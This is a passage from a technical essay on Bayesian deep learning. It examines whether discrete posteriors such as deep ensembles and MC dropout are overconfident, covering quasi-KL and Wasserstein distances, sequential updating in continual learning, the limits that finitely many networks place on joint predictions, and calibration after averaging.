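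Each tenfold narrowing eventually adds 2.3 nats. The divergence from the prior measures how much information a distribution implies was gained from the data, which gives a fairly precise sense in which an atom is overconfident about the weights. The exact posterior of a classifier implies a gain of at most $-\log p(D)$, which is finite, whereas an atom implies an infinite gain. By the same measure, full support does little to prevent overconfidence. A Gaussian with $\tau = 10^{-33}$ has full support but implies a gain of about 76 nats per weight, or more than a billion nats for 15 million weights.

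The table also suggests a way to remove the divergence. The gap between $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 2$ is 1.5 nats in every row, and only these gaps matter for training, which compares one $\theta$ with another. The diverging part is the same for both, so we can subtract it.

Hron and colleagues turned this into a general result. Gal and Ghahramani had avoided the infinity by using very narrow Gaussians instead of atoms, and Gal had later proposed restricting both $q$ and the prior to a shared grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches have the same limit as the Gaussians narrow or the grid becomes finer, after subtracting a constant that goes to infinity:

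$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{p(w_k)}$$

They call this the quasi-KL divergence. Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of atom $k$, while $p(w_k)$ is a density. The subtracted constant doesn't depend on where the atoms are. In the one-weight example it is $-\ln\tau - \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$, and the quasi-KL is $\theta^2/2 + 0.92$, where $\theta^2/2$ is an ordinary weight-decay penalty. Gal and Ghahramani's objective already had the same gradients as the limit, so the quasi-KL improves the justification for dropout training without changing the training.

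The quasi-KL can compare two dropout posteriors but can't compare either with a Gaussian, because the subtracted constant is infinite for atoms and zero for a Gaussian. Its minimum need not be zero, so the repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why dropout users usually have to choose the prior's settings by trial and error on validation data.

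The quasi-KL also does not reward atoms for spreading out. Suppose the posterior is a standard Gaussian and $q$ has two equally likely atoms. With atoms at −1 and 1 the quasi-KL is 0.73, but with atoms at −0.001 and 0.001 it is 0.23. The second pair scores better, although its two atoms are practically the same network. Hron and colleagues give dropout a well-defined objective, but their result does not show that dropout avoids overconfidence.

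### Distances that allow for atoms

Other measures of distance stay finite for atoms, but they differ in how heavily they penalize them. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Between a discrete $q$ and a continuous posterior it is always 1, the maximum, however many atoms $q$ has, because the set of atoms has probability one under $q$ and zero under the posterior.

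The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Under this distance, an atom near a region of high posterior probability approximates that region reasonably well, even though the two never coincide. Hron and colleagues mention it as a proper measure that can handle atoms, though it takes more computation.

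The measures can rank the same approximations in opposite orders. In this table the posterior is a standard Gaussian over one weight:

| Approximation $q$ | KL from $q$ to the posterior | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom at 0 | Infinite | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian at 0, standard deviation 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Two atoms, at −0.67 and 0.67 | Infinite | 1 | 0.47 |
| Ten atoms, at the 5th, 15th, …, 95th percentiles | Infinite | 1 | 0.13 |

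The narrow Gaussian is the only approximation with full support, and it ranks best by both KL divergence and total variation. By Wasserstein distance, it is barely better than a single atom and about six times worse than ten atoms. The Wasserstein ranking seems more sensible for someone who wants to know how widely the plausible weights range.

A sequence of distributions converges weakly to the posterior if the average of every bounded continuous function approaches its average under the posterior. The distribution over an ideal sampler's $K$ stored networks converges in this sense as $K$ grows, even though its total variation distance from the posterior stays at 1. A network's predicted probability $p(y \mid x, w)$ is bounded and, for standard architectures, continuous in the weights, so weak convergence is enough for the averaged predictions to approach the exact ones. This doesn't justify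 deep ensembles in general, because adding members brings an ensemble closer to the distribution that training produces, which need not be the posterior.

The one-weight example also makes approximation with atoms look easier than it is with many weights. In $d$ dimensions (above two), halving the Wasserstein distance takes about $2^d$ times as many atoms. That is about a thousand times as many for ten weights and an infeasible number for 15 million, so no real ensemble closely approximates the posterior over the whole weight space. But estimating one averaged prediction takes far fewer networks than approximating the whole posterior.

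### Replies to the argument

One can resist the conclusion by denying that $q$ expresses beliefs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes a deep ensemble in two equivalent ways: as an approximate posterior made of point masses, or as a direct approximation of the predictive integral. Someone who only wants the value of the integral can use the ensemble without believing that all other weights have zero probability, just as a surveyor can estimate a field's area from its width at ten places without believing that it has no width elsewhere.

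Wilson takes this view of deep ensembles, writing that for accurate predictions "we do not need samples from a posterior, or even a faithful approximation". The aim is to evaluate the posterior where it contributes most to the integral, which means finding networks that fit the data well but predict differently from each other, since a near-copy of an existing member adds almost nothing. Wilson and Izmailov defend the same position while also insisting that a model's prior should have wide support. These positions are compatible because a zero in $q$ may only mean that nobody evaluated the integrand there, whereas a zero in the prior prevents the model from ever learning what it rules out.

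If $q$ is just a tool, the original argument loses its first premise, but the user still needs a reason to think the tool is accurate. Standard numerical integration rules set a weight for each point and come with error bounds, whereas a deep ensemble weights its members equally and has no comparable bound. The reply also doesn't cover uses in which $q$ has to represent beliefs, such as serving as the prior for new data.

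*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) keeps the belief interpretation and argues that the ensemble is an exact posterior for an unusual prior. It uses empirical Bayes, choosing the prior that makes the data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. These settings all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members have all reached the maximum likelihood is therefore an exact posterior for a prior with the same atoms.

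This answers the complaint that ensembles aren't Bayesian, but it barely addresses overconfidence. A single maximum-likelihood network meets the same conditions, so it too would count as an exact posterior. The argument only moves the certainty from the posterior into the prior, where Cromwell's rule applies most directly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong, since it makes Bayesian inference trivial.

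Farquhar's thesis instead gives up on ranking approximations by their distance from the posterior. It lists four candidate measures: the KL divergence in each direction, the Wasserstein distance and the largest difference in density. Each could compare distributions over weights, functions or predictions. Farquhar sees no clear reason to call any of these measures correct, and the best approximation by one can be poor by another. For example, if the posterior has several peaks, minimising the KL divergence in one direction gives an approximation that covers them all, while minimising it in the other gives one that fits a single peak.

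Farquhar proposes judging methods by their expected utility on a task instead. This requires choosing a loss for each kind of error and averaging it over the data and over weights drawn from $q$. Zero probability in weight space then counts against a method only if it leads to worse results on the task. Farquhar still regards probabilities as strengths of belief, and so recommends tasks that rely heavily on them, such as learning from several datasets in sequence or deciding which examples to label next.

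The proposal assumes that the data encountered in deployment come from the same distribution as the data already observed. A good score on familiar images is therefore weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar ones, where plausible networks are more likely to disagree and leaving some out could do more harm.

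## Using an approximate posterior as the prior for new data

Giving most weight settings zero probability does the clearest harm when someone wants to keep updating $q$, because Bayes' rule can then never restore them. Suppose a dataset $D_1$ arrives first and $D_2$ later, and the two are independent given the weights. Then

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) = \frac{p(D_2 \mid w)\,p(w \mid D_1)}{p(D_2 \mid D_1)}$$

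This is Bayes' rule with the posterior from $D_1$ as the prior. The update doesn't need $D_1$ itself and can be repeated for each new dataset. With exact inference, the order of the data doesn't affect the final posterior, as *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation* (2026) notes.

If a discrete $q$ replaces $p(w \mid D_1)$ as the prior for $D_2$, the new probability of each atom $w_k$ is proportional to $\pi_k\,p(D_2 \mid w_k)$, and every other setting stays at zero. The new data can still move probability between atoms, so Farquhar and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they describe the result in their blog post as "ignoring the new data".

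### An example with three atoms

Suppose the only unknown is a mean $m$, and each observation equals $m$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Three equally likely atoms at −1, 0.5 and 1.2 approximate a standard Gaussian prior on $m$. Then 20 observations arrive with an average of 3. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is $-10(3-m)^2$.

| Atom | Prior probability | Log-likelihood | Posterior probability |
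|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | −160 | $4 \times 10^{-56}$ |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | −62.5 | $8 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| 1.2 | 1/3 | −32.4 | Almost exactly 1 |

The odds of 1.2 over 0.5 are $e^{30.1}$, or about 12 trillion to one. The standard deviation of $m$ falls from 0.92 to 0.0000002, so the discrete posterior puts nearly all its probability on a value that fits the data badly. More data with the same average would concentrate it further. The standard Gaussian prior gives 2.86 ± 0.22 from the same observations.

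The error carries over to predictions. The discrete posterior's 95% interval for the next observation runs from −0.76 to 3.16, and if the true mean is 3, only 56% of new observations fall inside it. The Gaussian's interval, from 0.85 to 4.86, contains 95% of them. The missing values lead to badly calibrated predictions here because the new data favour a region that the atoms don't cover.

More atoms would solve the problem for a single unknown. About one in 320 random draws from the standard Gaussian lands within 0.22 of 2.86, so a thousand random atoms would include at least one such value about 96% of the time. But with ten unknown means that all shifted this far, only about one draw in $10^{25}$ would be that close on all ten.

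Full support doesn't guarantee a sensible update either. If we replace the atom at 1.2 with a Gaussian prior centred there with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same 20 observations move the estimate only to 1.29 ± 0.05. Unlike with the atom, more data can eventually correct the estimate, but it takes 400 observations averaging 3 to move it halfway from 1.2 to 3.

### The Split FashionMNIST test

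Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks without keeping the earlier data. Networks trained this way in the ordinary manner tend to lose their ability on old tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Variational Continual Learning, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to prevent this with sequential updating. For task $t$ it maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_t}\left[\log p(D_t \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\right)$$

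This is the evidence lower bound with $q_{t-1}$ as the prior, so the KL penalty discourages moving away from the posterior for the earlier tasks. If $q_{t-1}$ were discrete, the penalty would be infinite for any $q_t$ that put probability outside its atoms.

Farquhar and colleagues used this method to compare their radial posterior, which samples a random direction and then a distance from the mean, with the usual mean-field Gaussian. They split FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. The network had four hidden layers of 200 units and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. They stored no images from earlier tasks and tuned the training settings separately for each posterior. After all five tasks, the radial network still classified images from the first task well, while the Gaussian network was less accurate the older the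 task was.

Both posteriors have full support, so the experiment shows at most that one carries information forward better than the other. It can't show that full support is better than discrete support.

There is also a mistake in the experiment. Farquhar and colleagues later added a note that the prior loss lacked a term for a change of variables. The definition of the radial distribution gives an idea of its size. Let $r$ be the distance of a layer's $D$ weights from the prior mean, after dividing each weight's deviation by its width. The log density of a radial prior is then

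$$\log p(w) = -\frac{r^2}{2} - (D-1)\log r + \text{constant}$$

The second term accounts for the probability at distance $r$ spreading over a sphere whose area grows as $r^{D-1}$. The loss in the experiment included only the first term. Two hidden layers of 200 units have 40,000 weights between them, so moving from $r=1$ to $r=2$ should have increased the loss by about 27,700 nats, but increased it by only 1.5.

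The remaining penalty was that of an ordinary Gaussian prior with the same means and widths, so the experiment in effect converted each radial posterior into a Gaussian before using it as the next prior. The reported advantage may be real, but it is not evidence about sequential updating with a radial prior. In the 2022 thesis, Farquhar reworks the derivation, finds the calculation tractable but cumbersome, and recommends a Gaussian prior where possible.

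### Why full support does not prevent forgetting

Separate heads make the test easier. Suppose a network has learned to classify handwritten digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. If it is shown a 1, a multi-headed test limits its choice to 0 or 1. In a single-headed test it has to choose among all the digits, and it may answer 7 because it was trained on sevens more recently. Farquhar also points out that the derivation of sequential updating assumes a single set of weights for all tasks, an assumption that separate heads violate.

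In the thesis's single-headed tests, Variational Continual Learning without stored data forgot the old tasks completely. Average accuracy was roughly 100% after one task, 50% after two and 33% after three, as expected from a network that can do only the latest task. Elastic weight consolidation, which can be interpreted as using a different Gaussian approximation, did no better. In the original paper's single-headed test, the radial posterior retained somewhat more than the mean-field Gaussian. However, Farquhar and colleagues say that it did not solve the problem, and that test presumably had the same faulty prior loss.

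A mean-field Gaussian gives every region of weight space positive probability, so zero-probability regions can't explain this forgetting. Sequential updating is exact only if each prior is the exact posterior from the previous step. If that posterior has full support, the prior needs full support too, but full support doesn't ensure that the prior puts probability in the right places.

Farquhar suggests that the old information gets lost because the network is confidently wrong about new data. A network trained on zeros and ones is extremely confident when it first sees twos and threes, with an average predictive entropy of 0.003. The likelihood term then changes the weights sharply early in training and overwhelms the prior. In Permuted MNIST, a popular test that scrambles the pixels differently for each task, the entropy is 0.45 and the prior has more influence, so Farquhar considers the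 test unrealistically easy.

Errors can also build up from one update to the next. Melo, Abate and Gal (2024), in *Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning*, replace the single penalty with an average over the last $n$ posteriors, so that a bad posterior affects only $1/n$ of the total. Their objective also includes the likelihood of recent tasks, so the method needs some old data. On a single-headed version of Permuted MNIST with limited storage, its average accuracy was still about 90% after all the tasks. Adding stored data to the standard method helped only slightly on this benchmark, so the gain probably didn't come from storage alone.

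The opposite failure is a network that becomes too rigid to learn. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart et al., 2025) shows that the variance of each weight's Gaussian shrinks towards zero over many updates. This is reasonable if every update brings new evidence about the same task, but not if the data repeat or the task changes. In the example with an unknown mean, counting the same 20 observations ten times would reduce the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.07 without any new information.

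Bonnet and colleagues make the posterior gradually forget everything except the last $N$ batches. The variance of a weight then settles at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N H + 1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the average loss on a batch curves as that weight changes. A finite $N$ keeps the variance above zero. Their method beat established alternatives over 200 tasks in accuracy and in detecting out-of-distribution data, though those tasks were Permuted MNIST. It also did better when they trained on CIFAR-100 in stages. The price is that the method no longer aims at the posterior given all the data.

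*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar failure in networks whose weights can take only two values. Over a long stream of data, the probability of one value approaches 1, which removes the epistemic uncertainty and makes the weight very unlikely to change sign, even though both values may still have positive probability.

Even exact updating can fail if the model is wrong. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) updated a Gaussian belief about a single mean on 110 observations centred on −1, then on 110 centred on 1. The final belief was centred near zero, which fits neither set of observations. If the noise had unit variance, the belief's standard deviation would be about 0.07, putting both true means about 15 standard deviations from its centre. The prior covered every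 possible value of the mean, but the model assumed there was only one mean.

A good final approximation doesn't ensure that earlier predictions were good. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) makes this point about settings where a model predicts each observation before learning from it. Earlier theory mostly assumed exact updates, and the paper develops guarantees on the total predictive loss when each update is approximate.

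### Ways round the problem for discrete posteriors

One can fit a smooth distribution to the atoms and use that as the prior. In the three-atom example, a Gaussian with the atoms' mean and variance gives 2.84 ± 0.22 after the 20 observations, almost the same as the original prior gives.

Replacing an ensemble with a Gaussian is much harder for a neural network. Five ensemble members differ from their average in at most four independent directions, so a Gaussian with their exact covariance would give zero probability to almost all of weight space. Treating the weights as independent generally gives the Gaussian full support, but it is centred on the average of the members' weights, which may be a poor network if the members have their hidden units in different orders.

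Kessler and colleagues tried a more flexible fit on a toy problem with five two-class tasks and a network with ten hidden units. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but computationally demanding, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, and used the mixture as the prior for the next task. The network could solve all five tasks, since it reached 100% accuracy when it learned them together. When it learned them in sequence, it still forgot earlier tasks and did little better than a single-headed mean-field Gaussian.

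Networks drawn from the mixture predicted as well on the current task as the original samples did. Kessler and colleagues concluded that the mixture had removed probability from regions that mattered for the next task. A mixture of Gaussians has full support, so the probability there was presumably tiny rather than zero. Their result also shows that a posterior that predicts well on present data can be a poor prior for later data.

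Sequential Monte Carlo instead moves the atoms. It reweights them by the likelihood of the new data, copies those with high weight, drops most of the others, and then shifts each copy with random steps designed to preserve the target posterior. In the three-atom example, every copy would start at 1.2. A step to 1.5 raises the log-likelihood by 9.9 nats and lowers the log of the standard Gaussian prior by only 0.4, so the sampler would accept it. After enough steps, the copies would spread out around 2.86.

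But to accept or reject a step, the sampler needs the old posterior density at the new position, which the atoms don't provide. For a network, this generally means computing the likelihood of the old data again, so the old data must still be available. Kessler and colleagues considered sequential Monte Carlo but found it couldn't scale even to the small networks they were using.

A compromise is to update only part of the network. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the existing samples of the earlier layers and updates only the last layer sequentially. The last layer's weights can then take new values, but the earlier layers are still restricted to a finite set of samples. The approximation gets worse as networks get deeper, because the update covers a smaller share of the weights.

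Storing some old data is simpler than reusing the posterior as a prior, and often works better. In Farquhar's single-headed tests, 40 stored examples per task were enough for almost perfect performance on handwritten digits. Resetting the prior to its original form before each task made no important difference, so the inherited posterior contributed almost nothing beyond the stored examples.

Kessler and colleagues found a smaller and less reliable benefit. With 200 stored images per task, the average accuracy of Variational Continual Learning rose from 33% to 53% on digits and from 33% to 61% on clothing, with standard errors of 17 to 19 points. Their own method reached 94% and 83% with the same storage. It trains most of the network in the ordinary way and applies Bayesian updating only to the class frequencies and each class's average position in the network's internal features.

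An ensemble can use stored data too by training each member on a mixture of old and new examples. Gradient training can move the members anywhere in weight space, because it doesn't apply Bayes' rule to $q$. Training them only on the new data would also move them, but nothing would prevent forgetting.

If the old data are still available, the user can retrain the whole ensemble on the old and new data together. This takes $K$ full training runs, but the new atoms don't depend on the old ones, so no zeros carry over. The objection to discrete priors therefore matters most when the old data are gone. Farquhar gives the example of privacy laws that require an organisation to delete data but let it keep a model trained on them.

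## What a finite set of networks can say about epistemic uncertainty

Someone who only wants predictions never has to update $q$, so the zeros in weight space matter much less. The predictive distribution is an average of the networks' predictions over the posterior, and a small random sample can estimate an average well. However, a small sample distorts some other quantities, including the disagreement between networks used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

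### Estimating a single prediction

Draw $K$ networks independently from the exact posterior, and let $p_k$ be the probability that network $k$ gives to a particular class for a particular input. The expected value of their average is exactly the posterior's own average, so the estimate is unbiased. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{K}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{K}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the predicted probability across the posterior. The bound holds because a number between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. It gives a standard error of at most 0.22 for five networks and 0.05 for a hundred. The error only gets that large if half the posterior gives the class probability 0 and the other half gives it probability 1. If the networks' probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, five networks already bring the error down to 0.022.

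The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula. Five posterior samples estimate a prediction equally well for a network with ten weights and for one with 15 million, provided $V$ is the same, even though they leave far more of the larger weight space uncovered. (Successive samples from a Markov chain are usually correlated, so their error is larger than the formula gives for independent draws.)

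### Confidence and disagreement in small samples

Even when the probabilities averaged over $K$ networks are unbiased, their entropy is too low in expectation. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. The confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, is a convex function, so it tends to be too high.

The effect is largest when half the posterior mass is on networks that give class 0 probability 1 and the other half is on networks that give class 1 probability 1. Three sampled networks all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 0.637 nats. The expected entropy is therefore 0.477 nats, while the exact value is 0.693 nats.

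| Networks sampled | Chance that all agree | Expected entropy (nats) | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.477 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.577 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.640 | 0.62 |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-30}$ | 0.688 | 0.54 |
| Exact posterior | – | 0.693 | 0.50 |

If the posterior is right, either class is equally likely, so the predictions are correct half the time for any $K$. The three-network average has a mean confidence of 75%, so it is overconfident even though each network is a sample from the posterior. This overconfidence comes from using a finite set of networks. It shrinks as $K$ grows, and it affects a full-support Gaussian just as much if the user draws only three networks from it.

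The average entropy of the individual networks is unbiased, so the whole shortfall is in the epistemic part. When the networks disagree only mildly, $K$ of them recover on average a fraction $(K-1)/K$ of the true mutual information. The uncorrected sample variance of $K$ numbers underestimates the population variance by the same factor. Five networks therefore underestimate epistemic uncertainty by about 20%, and multiplying by $K/(K-1)$ removes most of the bias. The rule is close even in the extreme example, where it predicts that three networks recover 67% of the mutual information and they actually recover 69%.

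Because the fraction is similar for every input, this bias hardly changes how inputs rank by uncertainty. OOD detection depends only on that ranking, so the random error of a small sample harms it more than the bias does.

### Predictions about several inputs at once

Most evaluations score one label at a time. A joint prediction instead gives a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs, and with $K$ networks it is

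$$p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} p_k(y_t \mid x_t)$$

The product is inside the sum because one network has to account for all the labels together.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. Both have a 0.5 probability of heads on the next flip. Over two flips, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 0.25, whereas the other gives 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. Only the second coin carries epistemic uncertainty, and a single flip resolves it. Two networks can represent that coin exactly, so discrete support is sufficient in this case.

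The difference can change decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer who has one of two tastes. One film is almost certain to please the first type of viewer and not the second, and another does the reverse. Two other films each have a 0.62 probability of pleasing a viewer of unknown type, so they look better individually. But recommending those two leaves about a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither, while the first pair almost guarantees that the viewer likes one. The service can identify the better pair only if it keeps its predictions for the two tastes separate instead of averaging them.

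With more inputs, the finite number of networks becomes a real limit. The labels can at most reveal which of the $K$ networks is right, which provides no more than $\log K$ nats of information. For five networks the limit is 1.61 nats, however many labels arrive. One label with $C$ classes can't provide more than $\log C$ nats, so having only five networks adds no restriction on a single two-class prediction. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, five networks can express at most 1.61 of a possible 6.91 nats. If a posterior were evenly split on each of ten two-class inputs, independently, the labels would together provide 6.93 nats, but five networks could represent only 1.61. Once the labels have singled out one network, further labels have zero expected information gain under the ensemble.

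Wen and colleagues connect joint predictions to the zeros in $q$, which can make the KL divergence from the posterior to an ensemble infinite. They treat the divergence between the predictive distributions as finite for any finite number of joint predictions, which requires that the ensemble never give probability zero to labels that could occur. Under suitable conditions, this predictive divergence approaches the divergence from the posterior to the ensemble as the number of predictions goes to infinity.

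A coin of unknown bias shows how slowly the penalty can build up. Suppose the chance of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the approximation is five equally likely atoms at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The two distributions make the same prediction for one flip. The divergence between their joint predictions is 0.005 nats for ten flips but about 11 nats for a thousand, because a thousand flips are enough to distinguish a bias of 0.6 from both 0.5 and 0.7.

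Wen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint prediction reduces expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is this divergence. In the coin example, the bound is less than 0.1 for decisions that depend on ten flips. For a thousand flips it exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

Regression has a similar limit. Let $K$ networks each predict a number at $m$ inputs. The predictions vary around their mean in at most $K-1$ independent directions, so their covariance matrix has rank at most $K-1$. With five networks and 100 inputs, at least 96 independent linear combinations of the predictions have zero variance.

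One network in an ensemble of two might predict 10 at input A and 20 at input B, while the other predicts 12 and 26. For both networks, three times the prediction at A minus the prediction at B is 10, so the ensemble assigns no uncertainty to this relation, although no data established it. A third network probably would not satisfy it. This limitation does not affect the uncertainty at each input taken alone, so it matters mainly to someone who uses the whole covariance matrix of the predictions, for instance to choose a batch of experiments. Adding independent noise to each output would give the matrix full rank, but the noise would not represent any uncertainty about the weights.

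A Gaussian over all the weights doesn't have these limits built in. But a user who computes joint predictions from $K$ of its samples gets the same $\log K$ and rank limits, and has to draw more samples to relax them.

### Joint predictions in practice

These limits bound what $K$ networks could express. Osband and colleagues measured how well real methods do. They used random networks to generate two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, so they knew the true label probabilities. They then trained each method on datasets of several sizes and noise levels. The loss is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones, so lower is better.

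| Method | Support | Loss, one input | Loss, ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | One atom | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | Discrete | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| MC dropout | Discrete | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | Full | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Discrete | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | Discrete | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost identically on single inputs. On ten inputs, deep ensembles and MC dropout barely improve on a single network, which is a serious weakness. The type of support doesn't explain this weakness, because the full-support Gaussian has the highest loss and the two clearly better methods both have discrete support. One is an ensemble that adds a different fixed random function to each member's output, which keeps their predictions different where there are few data. The other, stochastic-gradient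 MCMC, performs best but takes orders of magnitude more computation.

Osband and colleagues also found that performance in a sequential decision task was closely correlated with the joint loss but not significantly correlated with the single-input loss. The problems were very small, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that covering all of weight space is what makes uncertainty estimates useful.

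### Ensemble members and dropout masks are not posterior samples

The error formulas above assume independent draws from the exact posterior, but ensemble members come from the distribution that training produces. A standard error of 0.05 for a hundred members does not measure the gap between that distribution's average and the posterior's. The gap could be positive or negative, because training may spread the networks more widely or more narrowly than the posterior does.

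Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of MC dropout's predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, although epistemic uncertainty should. Five years later, he and his colleagues still listed the quality of dropout's uncertainty estimates as a matter of significant disagreement.

A small linear model makes the objection concrete. Let 100 units, each with one weight, add up to a single output that has to match a mean of 2, with a dropout rate $p$ of 0.1 and no weight decay. The best setting gives every weight the value $\theta = 2/(90+0.1)$, and the output's standard deviation is then

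$$\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}\;\theta \approx 0.067$$

Dropout's spread here depends on the width of the layer and the dropout rate, but not on the number of observations $N$. If the observation noise has variance 1 and the prior is very wide, the exact posterior's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 10,000. Dropout therefore gives too little uncertainty with 100 observations and nearly seven times too much with 10,000. In a deeper network, training on more data may change how much the output depends on any one unit, and so change the spread.

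Tuning the dropout rate, which is the usual reply, can give the right amount of uncertainty at one input, provided that someone chooses the rate again as the data grow. In the example, a rate of about 0.2 would match the posterior for 100 observations, and about 0.0025 would match it for 10,000. But a single rate may not match the posterior at every input. And according to Le Folgoc and colleagues, users in practice choose the rate by hand to optimise something like accuracy, which needn't favour the right spread.

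Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest reading MC dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which the on–off switches have their own prior. On this reading, dropout fits a single value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior, which it never updates, so the data don't narrow the switches' distribution.

### Why averaging can cause underconfidence

If discreteness always led to overconfidence, an ensemble of well-calibrated networks should be overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved that the opposite happens. For a two-class problem with labels $y$ of 0 or 1, they define the deviation from calibration as

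$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error that the model expects. The score is positive for an overconfident model, negative for an underconfident one and zero for a calibrated one. For an equal-weight average they find

$$\mathrm{DC}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{DC}(p_k) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_j-p_k)^2\right]$$

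The last term can only lower the score. If every member is calibrated and at least two of them differ, the average is underconfident.

For example, suppose two doctors use independent tests, each right 80% of the time, to check a patient for a disease that half of such patients have. If both tests are positive, each doctor is calibrated in saying the disease is 80% likely. The average of their probabilities is also 80%, but the disease is actually 94% likely because two independent tests agree.

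The same identity also covers the earlier overconfidence result. If the model is right, one network drawn from the posterior has a score of $2V$, with $V$ now averaged over the inputs. It is overconfident because it leaves out the other plausible networks. The average of $K$ such networks scores $2V/K$, which stays positive but approaches zero as $K$ grows. If the members are instead calibrated and have the same spread, each scores zero and their average scores $-2V(K-1)/K$. So a finite set of networks can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how confident its members are.

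*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble's confidence in its chosen class can't exceed its members' average confidence in their own choices. If the members are calibrated, that average equals their average accuracy. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, so an ensemble of calibrated members is usually underconfident.

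Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100 fit this closely. The calibration errors here are ECE in percentage points:

| Predictions | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 |

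If the members were perfectly calibrated, the ensemble's mean confidence would be at most 70.8%, at least 7.6 points below its accuracy. The measured error is larger, at 13.2 points. The ordinary ensemble looked better calibrated than its members only because the members were overconfident. Scaling after averaging corrects most of the miscalibration and also gives the best NLL.

Adding members makes the underconfidence worse, but the effect levels off. On CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 training images, the calibration error rose from 7.3 for one network to 12.4 for four, 13.4 for eight and 13.9 for fifteen. The increases over a single network are nearly proportional to $(K-1)/K$, as the identity would suggest, although the identity applies to a different score.

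Methods other than deep ensembles can also become underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and tends to lower confidence. Averaging predictions then raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 4.9 to 9.1 for MC dropout and from 3.3 to 5.5 for SWAG, which samples from a Gaussian fitted to the training path. The effect comes from averaging different predictions, so using a Gaussian doesn't prevent it.

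### Tests of disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty

Calibration concerns the averaged prediction, so it doesn't establish whether the members disagree by the right amount. That is harder to assess because nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a large network.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated epistemic uncertainty without a prior by using the bootstrap, which gives the training examples random weights, retrains the network, and records how much the predictions change. They proved that the mutual information between bootstrapped networks approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow, if the model is correctly specified and the data uniquely determine the network's weights. They then split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed used in training, which is the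 only thing a deep ensemble varies.

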